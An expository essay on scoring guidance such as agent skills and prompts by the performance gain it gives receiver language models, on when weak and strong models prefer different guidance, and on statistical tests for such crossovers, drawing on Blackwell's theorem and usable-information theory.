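# When the most useful guidance for a weak model differs from the most useful for a strong one

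## Scoring guidance by how much it helps another model

Large language models often work from text that another model wrote or chose for them. One model may draft instructions for a second, find it a passage to read before it answers a question, or write solutions that developers later train it on. One way to judge such text is to give it to the second model and see whether that model does better. The result may depend on which model receives the text. Step-by-step instructions could help a weak model complete a task it would otherwise fail, but distract a strong model that already had a better method. Or a weak model could lose track of long instructions that a strong one follows easily.

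The word *artefact* will stand for any text that one model produces or selects and another model then uses: instructions, a prompt, a passage, a worked solution or a training example. The *receiver* is the model that gets the artefact and whose performance the tester measures. To score an artefact, the tester picks a set of tasks with checkable answers, runs the receiver on them without the artefact, runs it again on the same tasks with the artefact, and subtracts the first score from the second. The difference is the *gain*:

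u(a; r, t) = score of receiver r on tasks t with artefact a − score of r on t without a

A receiver that solves 40 of 100 tasks alone and 55 with the artefact has a gain of 15 points. This net figure could come from 15 new successes and no new failures, or from 25 new successes and 10 new failures. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *negative transfer* for a gain below zero, meaning that the receiver does worse with the artefact than without it.

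The idea predates the current generation of models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) valued an explanation by the accuracy it added to a student model learning to imitate a teacher model. The student saw the explanations during training but not during the test. For training examples, "with the artefact" likewise means "after training on it", while for instructions and passages it means that the receiver has the text in its input while it works. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction to score retrieved passages.

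The formula doesn't include how well the artefact reads or who wrote it. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave out text quality and score instructions by the change in performance. They also treat writing and receiving instructions as separate roles, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

Subtracting the baseline matters because a raw score reflects more than the guidance. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a task succeeds also depends on the model's ability, the software around the model and the difficulty of the task. A strong model with poor guidance will usually outscore a weak model with excellent guidance, so raw scores would make the poor guidance look better.

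The subtraction isolates the artefact's effect only if nothing else changes between the two runs. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the model version, the sampling settings, the tools, the limits on time and output, and the program that marks the answers. For the headline results, the receiver also has no memory of earlier runs, since remembering how it solved a task may help it do better the second time whatever guidance it has. A separate set of runs allows memory, to measure how much it contributes.

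Many receivers are agents, meaning models that work through a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. An agent runs in a harness, the program that carries out the model's actions and controls what text it receives. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore compute gains for each pairing of model and harness, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two receivers.

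Guidance can also save time or computation without raising the score. *SkillTester* (2026) credits guidance for these savings when the receiver succeeds both with and without it. The gain defined above doesn't include these savings, so they belong in a separate column.

### Agent skills and levels of detail

Much of the recent work on this question concerns *agent skills*. A skill is a reusable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

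A skill is a folder. The only file the Agent Skills standard requires is SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and the instructions. Scripts, templates and reference documents are optional. At startup the agent sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files as needed.

This loading scheme complicates the measurement, because an agent may never open a skill that would have helped it. Dong and colleagues therefore separate two conditions. In one, a person supplies the right skill for the task, so the result measures how much the instructions help once they have been found. In the other, the agent must choose from a whole library, so the result also depends on how well it finds the right skill. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by loading the skill explicitly at the start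 of each assisted run.

The same advice can fill two lines or a page. A skill for getting text out of PDF files might read, in a terse version:

> Extract the text with pdfplumber. Scanned pages need character recognition.

A detailed version could run:

> 1. Open the file with pdfplumber, a Python library.
> 2. Extract the text of each page in order.
> 3. If a page returns no text, treat it as a scan by converting it to an image and running character recognition.
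> 4. Join the results in page order and save them.

Both versions recommend the same tool and warn of the same exception. They differ in *granularity*, which is how much procedural detail an artefact spells out for the same underlying advice. Length is a poor measure of granularity. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* contrasts a PDF instruction of about 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with one of about 150, and recommends the shorter. Most of the additional text explains what a PDF is and why the library is a good choice. A receiver might do worse with the longer version because of this padding, so its score would be weak evidence about whether detailed steps help it.

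### A crossover in numbers

Suppose a tester gives a terse and a detailed skill to two receivers. The scores below are invented.

| Receiver | Score alone | With detailed skill | With terse skill | Gain, detailed | Gain, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 55 | 48 | +15 | +8 |
| Strong | 80 | 78 | 84 | −2 | +4 |

"Weak" and "strong" describe how well each receiver scores on these tasks without any artefact, as shown in the second column. A model's parameter count (how many adjustable numbers it contains) is only a proxy for this, because the same model can be strong at arithmetic and weak at booking flights.

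The weak receiver scores 7 points higher with the detailed skill than with the terse one, while the strong receiver scores 6 points lower. This is a *crossover*, where one receiver does better with artefact A than with B and another does the reverse. A tester could detect it from the four assisted scores alone, because subtracting the baseline of 40 from both 55 and 48 doesn't change the difference between them. The tester would need the unassisted runs to see that the detailed skill has pushed the strong receiver below its own baseline.

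If the strong receiver's score with the detailed skill were 86 instead of 78, its gains would be +6 with the detailed version and +4 with the terse one, against +15 and +8 for the weak receiver. The weak receiver would still benefit more from the additional detail, but both receivers would do best with the detailed skill. This is an *unequal gain* rather than a crossover, because the receivers gain different amounts but the same artefact is better for both.

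Negative transfer and a crossover can each occur without the other. If the strong receiver had scored 82 with the detailed skill, both skills would have helped both receivers, but the crossover would have remained because 82 is still less than 84. If it had scored 78 with the detailed skill and 76 with the terse one, both skills would have hurt it, but the detailed skill would have been the better one for both receivers. So a report that some guidance "helps weak models and harms strong ones" does not establish a crossover, because it describes only one artefact and a crossover requires comparing two.

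Medical statisticians have made the same distinction for decades. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015), in *Quint*, describe a *qualitative* interaction, in which treatment A is better for some patients and B for others, and a *quantitative* one, in which the same treatment is better for everyone by varying amounts. Only a qualitative interaction gives a doctor reason to prescribe different treatments to different patients.

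The table shows how much is lost by ignoring a crossover. Averaged over the two receivers, the detailed skill gains 6.5 points and the terse skill gains 6. A developer who looked only at these averages would call the skills nearly equal and perhaps ship the detailed one to everybody. Giving each receiver its better skill would gain 9.5 points on average. The ranking by average also depends on the mix of receivers, and a test with two strong models and one weak one would have put the terse skill ahead.

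A crossover remains whether gains are measured in points or as a share of headroom, the distance between the unassisted score and a perfect one. Dong and colleagues report both measures. The choice between them can change which receiver appears to benefit more from a skill. In points, the terse skill helps the weak receiver more (8 against 4). As a share of headroom, it helps the strong receiver more, because 4 of the 20 missing points is 20 percent and 8 of 60 is about 13. But the choice of measure can't change which skill helps a given receiver more, because both of that receiver's gains are divided by the same headroom.

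The discussion above treats scores as exact, but they vary from run to run. A reversal of a few points may be due to chance, which statistical tests can help assess.

### Three claims about rankings

Evidence about crossovers bears on three rival claims. The first is that one ranking of artefacts holds for all receivers, so if A beats B for one model, B never beats A for another. Under this claim, gains can still differ between receivers, and a skill can even harm some of them, as long as the alternative harms them at least as much.

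Common practice relies on something like this claim. The Agent Skills documentation says authors can build a skill once and use it with any compatible agent. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as designed to work across agents regardless of model or harness, and *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that builders of skill libraries typically reuse one wording for models of very different capacity. Sharing a file format does not by itself commit anyone to a shared ranking, since a file can load in every agent but help only some of them.

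The second claim is that the ranking changes in an orderly way with capability. In the table, the receiver that scores 40 alone does 7 points better with the detailed skill than with the terse one, while the receiver that scores 80 alone does 6 points worse. If this difference falls linearly between those two scores, it reaches zero at an unassisted score of about 62. The claim then predicts that an untested model that scores 50 alone should do better with the detailed skill, and one that scores 70 alone should do better with the terse skill.

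Weak models might need more detailed guidance than strong ones, or more concise guidance. Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model supplies steps that a skill leaves implicit, while a weak model omits them. Anthropic similarly warns skill authors that what works for Opus, its more powerful model, "might need more detail for Haiku", its faster and cheaper one. But Yu and colleagues note that smaller models may make poorer use of long texts, in which case they would do better with concise guidance, though weaker reasoning might equally mean they need explicit steps.

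The argument from missing steps does not by itself establish a crossover. If a strong model can supply the steps itself, the detailed skill should add little for it, so the weak model gains more. For a crossover, the detail must also hurt the strong model. It might replace a better procedure that the model would have chosen, or take up space in its context. Anthropic points out that once a skill is loaded, every token in it competes with the conversation and the rest of the model's context.

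The third claim is that the ranking of skills depends on the individual receiver. Two models that both score 80 without a skill could then benefit most from different skills, perhaps because their training differed or because their harnesses present the instructions differently. Knowing a model's capability would not help in choosing a skill for it. Han and colleagues take a similar position, calling the usefulness of a skill a configuration-dependent property "rather than an intrinsic one", where a configuration is a model together with its agent software.

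A single genuine crossover is enough to refute the first claim for the artefacts and tasks in question, but it can't distinguish between the other two. When one weak and one strong receiver benefit most from different guidance, as in the table, the difference could reflect an orderly change with capability or a quirk of either model. Telling these apart requires testing several receivers with a range of unassisted scores, ideally including some with the same score but different origins.

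The answer determines whether a developer can use a score from one receiver to choose guidance for another. If skills rank the same for every receiver, the developer can compare them on one cheap model and use the best one everywhere, although the size of the gain may differ. If the ranking shifts with capability, the developer also needs to know how the new receiver performs unaided, and should expect to revise the guidance when a stronger model replaces an old one. If the ranking is particular to each receiver, the developer needs to test the skills again on every new model.

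Vendors already advise some caution about reusing guidance across models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to start fresh with the smallest prompt that does the job, rather than carry over every old instruction. Anthropic recommends testing a skill on every model that will use it and aiming for instructions that work well with all of them. Such instructions can exist even when there is a crossover. The terse skill in the table helps both receivers, and a developer who can maintain only one version might sensibly choose it, although the weak receiver would score 7 points lower than with the version that suits it best.

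The choice of receiver matters even more when the score is used in training. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a method that bases part of a model's reward on whether a second model can take over its reasoning partway through and finish correctly. If rankings differ between receivers, replacing the second model changes which reasoning the first learns to write.

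## When theory allows one artefact to be better for every receiver

In the 1950s, statisticians worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone who makes perfect use of it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares experiments, meaning any procedures that yield a signal about an unknown fact. A note that one model writes for another is such a signal. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, the paper calls experiment A more informative than B if a decision maker can achieve with A anything achievable with B, whatever the decision.

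The results concern an *ideal reader*, which knows how reliable the text is, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence), picks the action with the highest expected score, and uses no time or compute to read.

### Noisy copies

Suppose a program is failing because of its parser or its database, with equal probability, and a receiver must decide which to repair. Note A is right about the faulty component 90 percent of the time. Note B is a careless copy of A, made by a copyist who knows nothing about the program and writes down the wrong component one time in eight. B is right when A is right and the copy is faithful, or when A is wrong and the slip happens to correct it:

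0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8

A receiver that earns a point for each correct repair averages 0.9 with A and 0.8 with B. Under different stakes, repairing the parser might earn 1 point if the parser is at fault and lose 5 if it isn't, while doing nothing earns 0. When A reads "parser", a repair is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so the receiver should make it. When B reads "parser", a repair is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the receiver should leave the program alone. Each note reads "parser" half the time, so A is worth 0.2 per task and B is worth nothing. If a wrong repair lost 10 points, neither note would justify a repair and they would tie, but no choice of stakes makes B the better note.

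This is because a receiver with A can imitate a receiver with B. It can roll an eight-sided die, swap the component's name if the die lands on one, and follow the plan it would have used with B. It then does as well as if it had B, and it may do better by not rolling the die. Statisticians call B a *garbling* of A. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives this imitation argument for all garblings.

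The converse is harder to prove. If every ideal reader does at least as well with A as with B, then B must be a garbling of A. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states of the world and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the limit on the number of outcomes.

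A summary written from a document alone is a garbling of the document, because anyone with the document could produce it. A terse skill that an editor makes by deleting steps from a detailed one is also a garbling, so an ideal reader never does worse with the detailed skill than with the terse one. If the terse skill in the earlier table of invented scores was made this way, an ideal reader could not score 6 points higher with it, as the strong receiver does.

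### Signals with no common ranking

Most pairs of texts are not garblings of each other. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in the parser, the network or the database. Note A always correctly states whether the parser is at fault, and Note B always correctly states whether the database is. Neither is a garbling of the other, because "not the parser" leaves the network and the database equally likely, and randomly altering the note cannot reveal which is at fault.

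An engineer deciding whether to replace the parser is always right with A. With B, the engineer is right whenever the database is at fault and otherwise has to guess between the parser and the network, so the success rate is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. An engineer deciding whether to replace the database is always right with B and right 2/3 of the time with A. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that such opposite preferences prove that neither signal is a garbling of the other.

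These engineers face different decisions, but a crossover requires two receivers working on the same tasks. Ideal readers can still disagree about which artefact is better for the same tasks if they start with different information. Suppose the task is to name the faulty component, and B is now right about the database only 90 percent of the time. The weak receiver has no other information, while the strong one can check the parser for itself.

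| Ideal reader | Score alone | With A (is it the parser?) | With B (is it the database?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no other knowledge | 33 | 67 | 60 |
| Strong, can check the parser | 67 | 67 | 93 |

The strong receiver identifies every parser fault unaided. With B, it also chooses correctly between the other two components 90 percent of the time, so it is right in 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9, or about 93 percent, of cases. The weak receiver learns slightly more from A, which is always right. This crossover occurs even though both receivers reason perfectly and neither note hurts either of them.

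Capability doesn't cause the reversal here. Another ideal reader, able to check the database but not the parser, would also score 67 alone, but 100 with A and 67 with B. Two equally strong receivers would then need different notes, as we would expect if rankings depend on the individual receiver.

Prior knowledge can't reverse the order of a text and its garbling, at least when that knowledge is independent of both texts given the true state. Blackwell proved that adding the same independent evidence to both preserves their ranking. But he also showed that a small change can remove such a ranking. For example, a signal that reads "yes" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states outranks its garbling, which has probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the second signal's middle probability is 0.51 instead, neither signal outranks the other, although the second is still far vaguer.

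Ideal readers will therefore seldom all agree on which of two independently written skills is better. Economists get more complete rankings by requiring less agreement. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes Lehmann's order, which ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because it considers only decisions where higher actions suit higher states, as when a doctor gives larger doses for more severe illness.

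### Why an ideal reader never loses by reading

A blank page is a garbling of every text, so an ideal reader does at least as well with a text as without it. In symbols, where x is the text and a is the action:

average over x of [max over a of expected score given x] ≥ max over a of expected score without x

On the left, the reader picks the best action after seeing each text, while on the right it picks one action without seeing any. The left side can't be smaller, because the reader could always ignore the text and choose that same action. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits versions of this result to L. J. Savage and I. J. Good, and extends it to readers who learn from uncertain evidence.

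The result holds only on average, so a note that is right 90 percent of the time still misleads its reader on one task in ten. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, observes that Good's argument assumes the reader is certain it will update properly, and shows that without this certainty it can be rational to refuse free, relevant information. The result can also fail in games, where opponents may change their moves because a player is better informed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives cases where the informed player ends up worse off. Fixing a bug or answering a question usually involves no such opponent.

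Language models sometimes score worse with instructions than without them. When the drop is too large and consistent to be chance, the receiver is not an ideal reader of that text. It may have given the text too much weight, been unable to ignore it, or used capacity it needed for the task to read it.

### Usable information for limited readers

An ideal reader also has unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon's *mutual information*, the standard measure of how many bits a text X carries about an answer Y, sets no limit on the reader's computation. By this measure, an encrypted message carries as many bits about its subject as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

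Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with a limited one. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes a text x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every possible answer. A prediction costs −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/4 costs 2 bits. The family's uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any of its rules can achieve, with or without the text:

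H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over rules f in V

H_V(Y | ∅) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y), over rules f in V

*Predictive V-information* is the reduction in cost that the text makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise it counts only what the reader can use.

Rewriting can add usable information. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a coded note contains two random binary digits that differ exactly when the answer is 1. A reader that can compare the digits gets the full 1 bit. A limited reader whose rules can each look at only one digit gets nothing, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever answer is correct. Replacing the two digits with the answer itself leaves the Shannon information at 1 bit but raises the limited reader's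 usable information from 0 to 1 bit.

Under the *data processing inequality* in Shannon's theory, no processing of a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. The rewriting obeys this rule, and *Data Checklist* (2024) states that a transformation of this kind "can only make existing information more usable". Spelling out a skill's steps can help a weak receiver in the same way, even if a strong one could work them all out from the terse version.

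Limited readers can also reverse Blackwell's ranking. An alternative to the coded note is a plain note that states the answer and is right 80 percent of the time. With the coded note, the reader that can compare digits is right 100 percent of the time and the limited reader 50 percent. With the plain note, both are right 80 percent of the time, so the limited reader does better with it. Yet the plain note is a garbling of the coded one, because anyone who decoded the answer could produce the plain note by adding errors. Blackwell's guarantee fails because the limited reader can't decode the answer.

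Xu and colleagues found that information hidden from one family of classifiers was still available to others. On three datasets about people, they trained representations of the data to conceal a sensitive attribute, such as sex or age, from one family. Other families usually extracted more information about the attribute than the family used in training. In one case, a small neural network scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

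A larger predictive family predicts at least as well from a given text as a smaller one, because it contains all the smaller family's rules. But it may also predict better without the text, so its gain from the text can be larger or smaller than the smaller family's. A stronger receiver should therefore score at least as well as a weaker one when both have the text, but it needn't benefit more from it.

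V-information itself is never negative, because its definition requires that the model be able to ignore its input. If a rule available to the model can make a prediction, the model must also have a rule that makes that prediction whatever the input. Xu and colleagues call this *optional ignorance* and prove that without it V-information can be negative. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a neural network whose frozen first layer mixes two inputs. The later layers can't ignore just one of the inputs, whereas a trainable first layer could learn to give that input zero weight.

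The theory has limited implications for a model reading a skill in its prompt, because V-information describes the best rule in a family, which researchers approximate by training the model on that kind of text. A deployed receiver with fixed weights is a single rule, and it may be a poor one for this text. Its measured gain from the skill can be negative even if training would have taught it to benefit.

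#### Single cases and training data

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for one input x and its correct answer y. They fine-tune one copy of a model with the inputs, giving g′, and another with blank inputs, giving g. The *pointwise V-information* is then:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model sees the input, the PVI is about 0.68 bits. If it falls to 0.2, the PVI is about −1.32 bits. So a text can mislead a model on one task even though V-information, the average PVI over the whole distribution, can't be negative. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, "Wash you!" had a PVI of −4.6 bits, so seeing the sentence cut the probability of the correct label to about 1/24 of what it was without the sentence.

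Ethayarajh and colleagues also used PVI to compare which inputs were informative for different models. The correlation in PVI between models exceeded 0.80 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset. This is only indirect evidence about crossovers, because the inputs were separate test questions, not alternative pieces of guidance for the same question.

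Training examples change the reader itself, so they need another measure. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider every program that can model a dataset within a time limit T, and select the one with the smallest total of its own length and the bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. *Epiplexity* is the length of that program, and measures the structure a reader with limited computation can learn. The remaining bits measure what still looks random to that reader. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator comes from a short seed, but to a reader without the seed it looks almost entirely random, with hardly any structure to learn.

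*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds a limit on the learner's size and concludes that useful data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current learner. That would favour steadily harder examples as a learner improves. But more computing power doesn't always mean more structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A reader with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, while a limited one has to learn about the larger moving patterns that emerge. They also warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

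### Four ways a ranking can reverse

*The receiver already has the information.* This caused the crossover between ideal readers in the debugging example. A detailed skill might explain a common library, while a short one gives a company's unusual file-naming rule. A weak receiver may need the explanation more than the rule, but a strong receiver that can already use the library benefits only from the rule. Putting both in one skill would remove this cause of reversal if reading the additional text had no downside.

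*The receiver can't carry out what the text leaves implicit.* The coded note was useless to a reader that couldn't compare two digits. Explicit text helps such a reader, but a crossover also requires that text to be worse for the strong reader. The plain note was worse because it contained errors. A skill writer who spells out steps might similarly make the text worse for a strong model by prescribing one method where the terse version allowed several.

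*The text replaces a better method.* Suppose a detailed skill prescribes a method that succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, and receivers always follow it. A terse skill only warns of a common error, which adds 5 percentage points to the success rate of whatever method the receiver already uses. A weak receiver whose own method succeeds on 40 percent of tasks scores 60 with the detailed skill and 45 with the terse one. A strong receiver whose own method succeeds on 80 percent scores 60 with the detailed skill and 85 with the terse one. An ideal reader in the strong receiver's place would have kept its own method when given the detailed skill.

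Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a numerical example of this failure. A decision maker can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or act, for a payoff of 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state exceeds 60 percent. That probability starts at 50 percent, and an encouraging signal raises it to 9/16, about 56 percent, so the decision maker should still do nothing. A reader that overreacts and believes 5/8, or 62.5 percent, will act and lose 1.875 on average each time it sees the signal, so it would be better off without the information.

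A reader that underreacts to evidence can benefit from each of two signals and still do better with the less informative one. With the same payoffs, Whitmeyer considers a reader whose belief moves only half as far as it should. One signal leaves the correct probability of the good state at 0 or 3/4, and this reader earns 5 on average from it, as much as an ideal reader would. A more informative signal leaves the probability at 0, 5/8 or 7/8, each equally often. An ideal reader again earns 5, but the underreacting reader fails to act when the probability is 5/8 and earns about 4.6. A receiver that never shows negative transfer can therefore rank texts differently from an ideal reader.

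*Reading uses attention or steps.* Suppose an agent may take at most 30 actions, and a detailed skill adds six checks. A strong agent that usually finishes in 15 actions still finishes in time, but a weak agent that needs 27 runs out of actions, so it does better with the terse skill. The terse skill can also be better for a strong receiver, if the additional text doesn't help it and reading that text uses any attention or steps. Detail has some benefit and some burden for each receiver, and a crossover occurs when the benefit is larger for one receiver and the burden is larger for another. Psychologists call a similar burden in people cognitive load.

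Theory thus permits reversals in both directions. We need experiments to find out which direction is common, and they can also help identify the cause. Raising the limit on actions should remove a reversal caused by running out of steps, but it won't stop a strong agent from following a method worse than its own.

### Measuring a relation

An artefact's usefulness can depend on the receiver and still be objective, as many relational properties are. Chocolate is toxic to dogs at doses that people tolerate, and toxicologists can measure the harmful dose for each species. Similarly, once a tester fixes the receiver and the tasks, an artefact's gain is a number that a second tester can check. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information approaches the true value as the sample grows. The error typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, so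 halving it takes about four times as many.

One part of usefulness doesn't depend on the receiver. Whether a terse skill is a garbling of a detailed one depends only on the two texts and the states they describe, so a statistician could in principle settle it without running any model. But this comparison can only rank skills, not score them. It also leaves many pairs unranked, and its guarantee holds only for ideal readers.

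An average over receivers is meaningful when each receiver is weighted by the share of tasks it will handle. If a developer must send one skill to all of them, the weighted average gain in points is the number of additional successes to expect per 100 tasks. In the earlier table, the detailed skill is 7 points better for the weak receiver and 6 points worse for the strong one, so it has the higher average only if the weak receiver handles more than 6/13 of the tasks, or about 46 percent. Without a reason for choosing the weights, the average doesn't settle which skill is better.

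The average also needs a unit that means the same thing for every receiver. With equal weights, the detailed skill has a slightly higher average gain in points, but the terse skill has a higher average gain as a share of headroom, at 16.7 percent against 7.5 percent. Points are the natural unit when each completed task has the same value whichever model completes it.

A developer can avoid both choices if one skill is best for every receiver in use, because that skill has the highest average under any weights, whether results are measured in points or as a share of headroom. This requirement is much weaker than Blackwell's, since it covers only a short list of models and one set of tasks. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes economists similarly restricting the class of decision problems to get more complete rankings.

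## How to tell a real reversal from noise

A crossover depends on two differences, one for each receiver. For a receiver r, let

D(r) = score of r with artefact A − score of r with artefact B

There is a crossover if D is positive for one receiver and negative for the other. Test results are good evidence of a crossover only if D is also too far from zero for each receiver to be explained by chance.

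The unassisted score cancels out of D, so chance errors in that score don't affect it. They do affect the plots some testers make of the gain from a single artefact against the unassisted score. If a receiver scores low by chance in its unassisted run, its baseline is too low and its gain is too high by the same amount, so chance alone makes weaker-looking receivers appear to gain more.

### Why the sign matters more than the size

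The size of a difference depends on the scale of measurement. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a memory experiment in which recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. This is an interaction, because the effect of time depends on the condition. The experiment measures the probability of a correct response, and nobody knows the curve that links this probability to the quality of the stored information. Loftus draws four possible curves, of which two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it. The larger fall in recall therefore doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition.

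The same thing can happen with unequal gains. In the earlier table of invented scores, the terse skill helped the weak receiver more in points but helped the strong receiver more as a share of headroom, so which receiver benefits more depends on the scale used.

A crossover survives the switch from points to headroom, and it also survives any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. For example, converting the table's four assisted scores to logarithms or to odds (successes per failure) doesn't change which skill is better for either receiver. But crossovers are rare in published psychology. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, classified 66 statistically significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were crossovers.

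This protection covers average scores, not the marking of individual tasks. Suppose a receiver scores 0.6 on every task with A, but with B it scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. Its average is higher with A (0.6 against 0.5), but if the pass mark is 0.7, it passes no tasks with A and half of them with B. The tester should therefore choose the marking rule before seeing any results.

### How many trials a test needs

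Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance variation. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. *Data noise* arises because the tester happened to use one set of questions rather than another equally good one. The *standard error* measures the typical size of the resulting error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a success rate p measured on n independent pass-or-fail trials, and for the difference between two such rates:

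SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

SE(D) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With 140 trials per condition and success near 50 percent, the standard error is about 4 points for each score and about 6 points for the difference between two scores. A measured difference of 5 points would have a 95 percent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors each way) of about −7 to +17 points.

Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of trials. To detect a true difference of 5 points when success is near 50 percent, each condition needs

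n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With only 140 trials per condition, that chance is about 13 percent. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many trials.

These figures assume that the runs with A and the runs with B are independent. A tester can reduce the standard error by giving the receiver the same tasks with both texts and computing the difference task by task, because a hard task lowers both scores together. Wang gives an example with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of their difference is about 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. It falls to 1 or 2 points if the tester also averages many answers to each problem.

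Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. A tester could reach 140 trials by running 140 tasks once each or 14 tasks ten times each, but in the second case the standard error has to be calculated from the 14 task averages. The standard error also has to account for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring the grouping gave a standard error about a third of the correct size.

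Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer with exactly 14 recurring tasks needs only the accuracy on those tasks and can ignore data noise. Anyone claiming that strong models do better with terse skills is making a claim about the wider population, and has to include data noise.

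### Different winners by chance

A tester might give three versions of a skill to four models, find that the top-scoring version differs from model to model, and conclude that each model needs its own. If the three versions are in fact equally good and the scores are independent, each model's winner is a random draw. The probability that all four draws agree is

3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27

If the versions are equally good, noise alone makes the models disagree about the best one 26 times out of 27. Disagreement is also likely when one version is best for every model. If that version is 5 points better than the others, and each model runs each version on 140 trials with success near 50 percent, it comes first for a given model about 69 percent of the time and for all four models only about 22 percent of the time.

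When different versions of the guidance score highest for two models, comparing those versions on the same scores always shows an apparent reversal, because each model necessarily scored higher with its own winner than with the other's. With three equally good versions and 140 trials, each model's gap averages about 5 points, and it should vanish on new tasks. A tester who selects or edits guidance for each model therefore has to compare the results on tasks that played no part in the selection.

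Testing many pairs of texts creates a similar problem. Ten skills make 45 pairs, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate could produce about two reversals by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed a public comparison of models. When it corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

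### The Gail–Simon test

An ordinary interaction test checks whether D differs between receivers, but D also differs when gains are in the same direction and unequal in size. Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, developed a test for crossovers between groups of patients. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that D is zero or positive in every group, or zero or negative in every group.

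Applied to receivers, the test divides each D by its standard error and squares the result. It then sums the squares separately for receivers with a positive D and those with a negative D. The test statistic is the smaller sum, which is large only when there is strong evidence in both directions.

With two receivers, the formula in Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* implies that a reversal is significant at the 5 percent level when one receiver's measured difference between the texts is more than about 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other's is more than 1.645 below. The threshold is lower than the usual 1.96 because a false alarm can occur in only one direction. In the worst case, one receiver does much better with A while the other does equally well with both texts. The second receiver's measured difference will then fall more than 1.645 standard errors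 below zero 5 percent of the time.

The invented table fails this test if each score comes from 140 independent trials. The weak receiver's difference of +7 and the strong receiver's difference of −6 are 1.2 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. If those were the true differences, the tester would need about 800 trials per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reversal.

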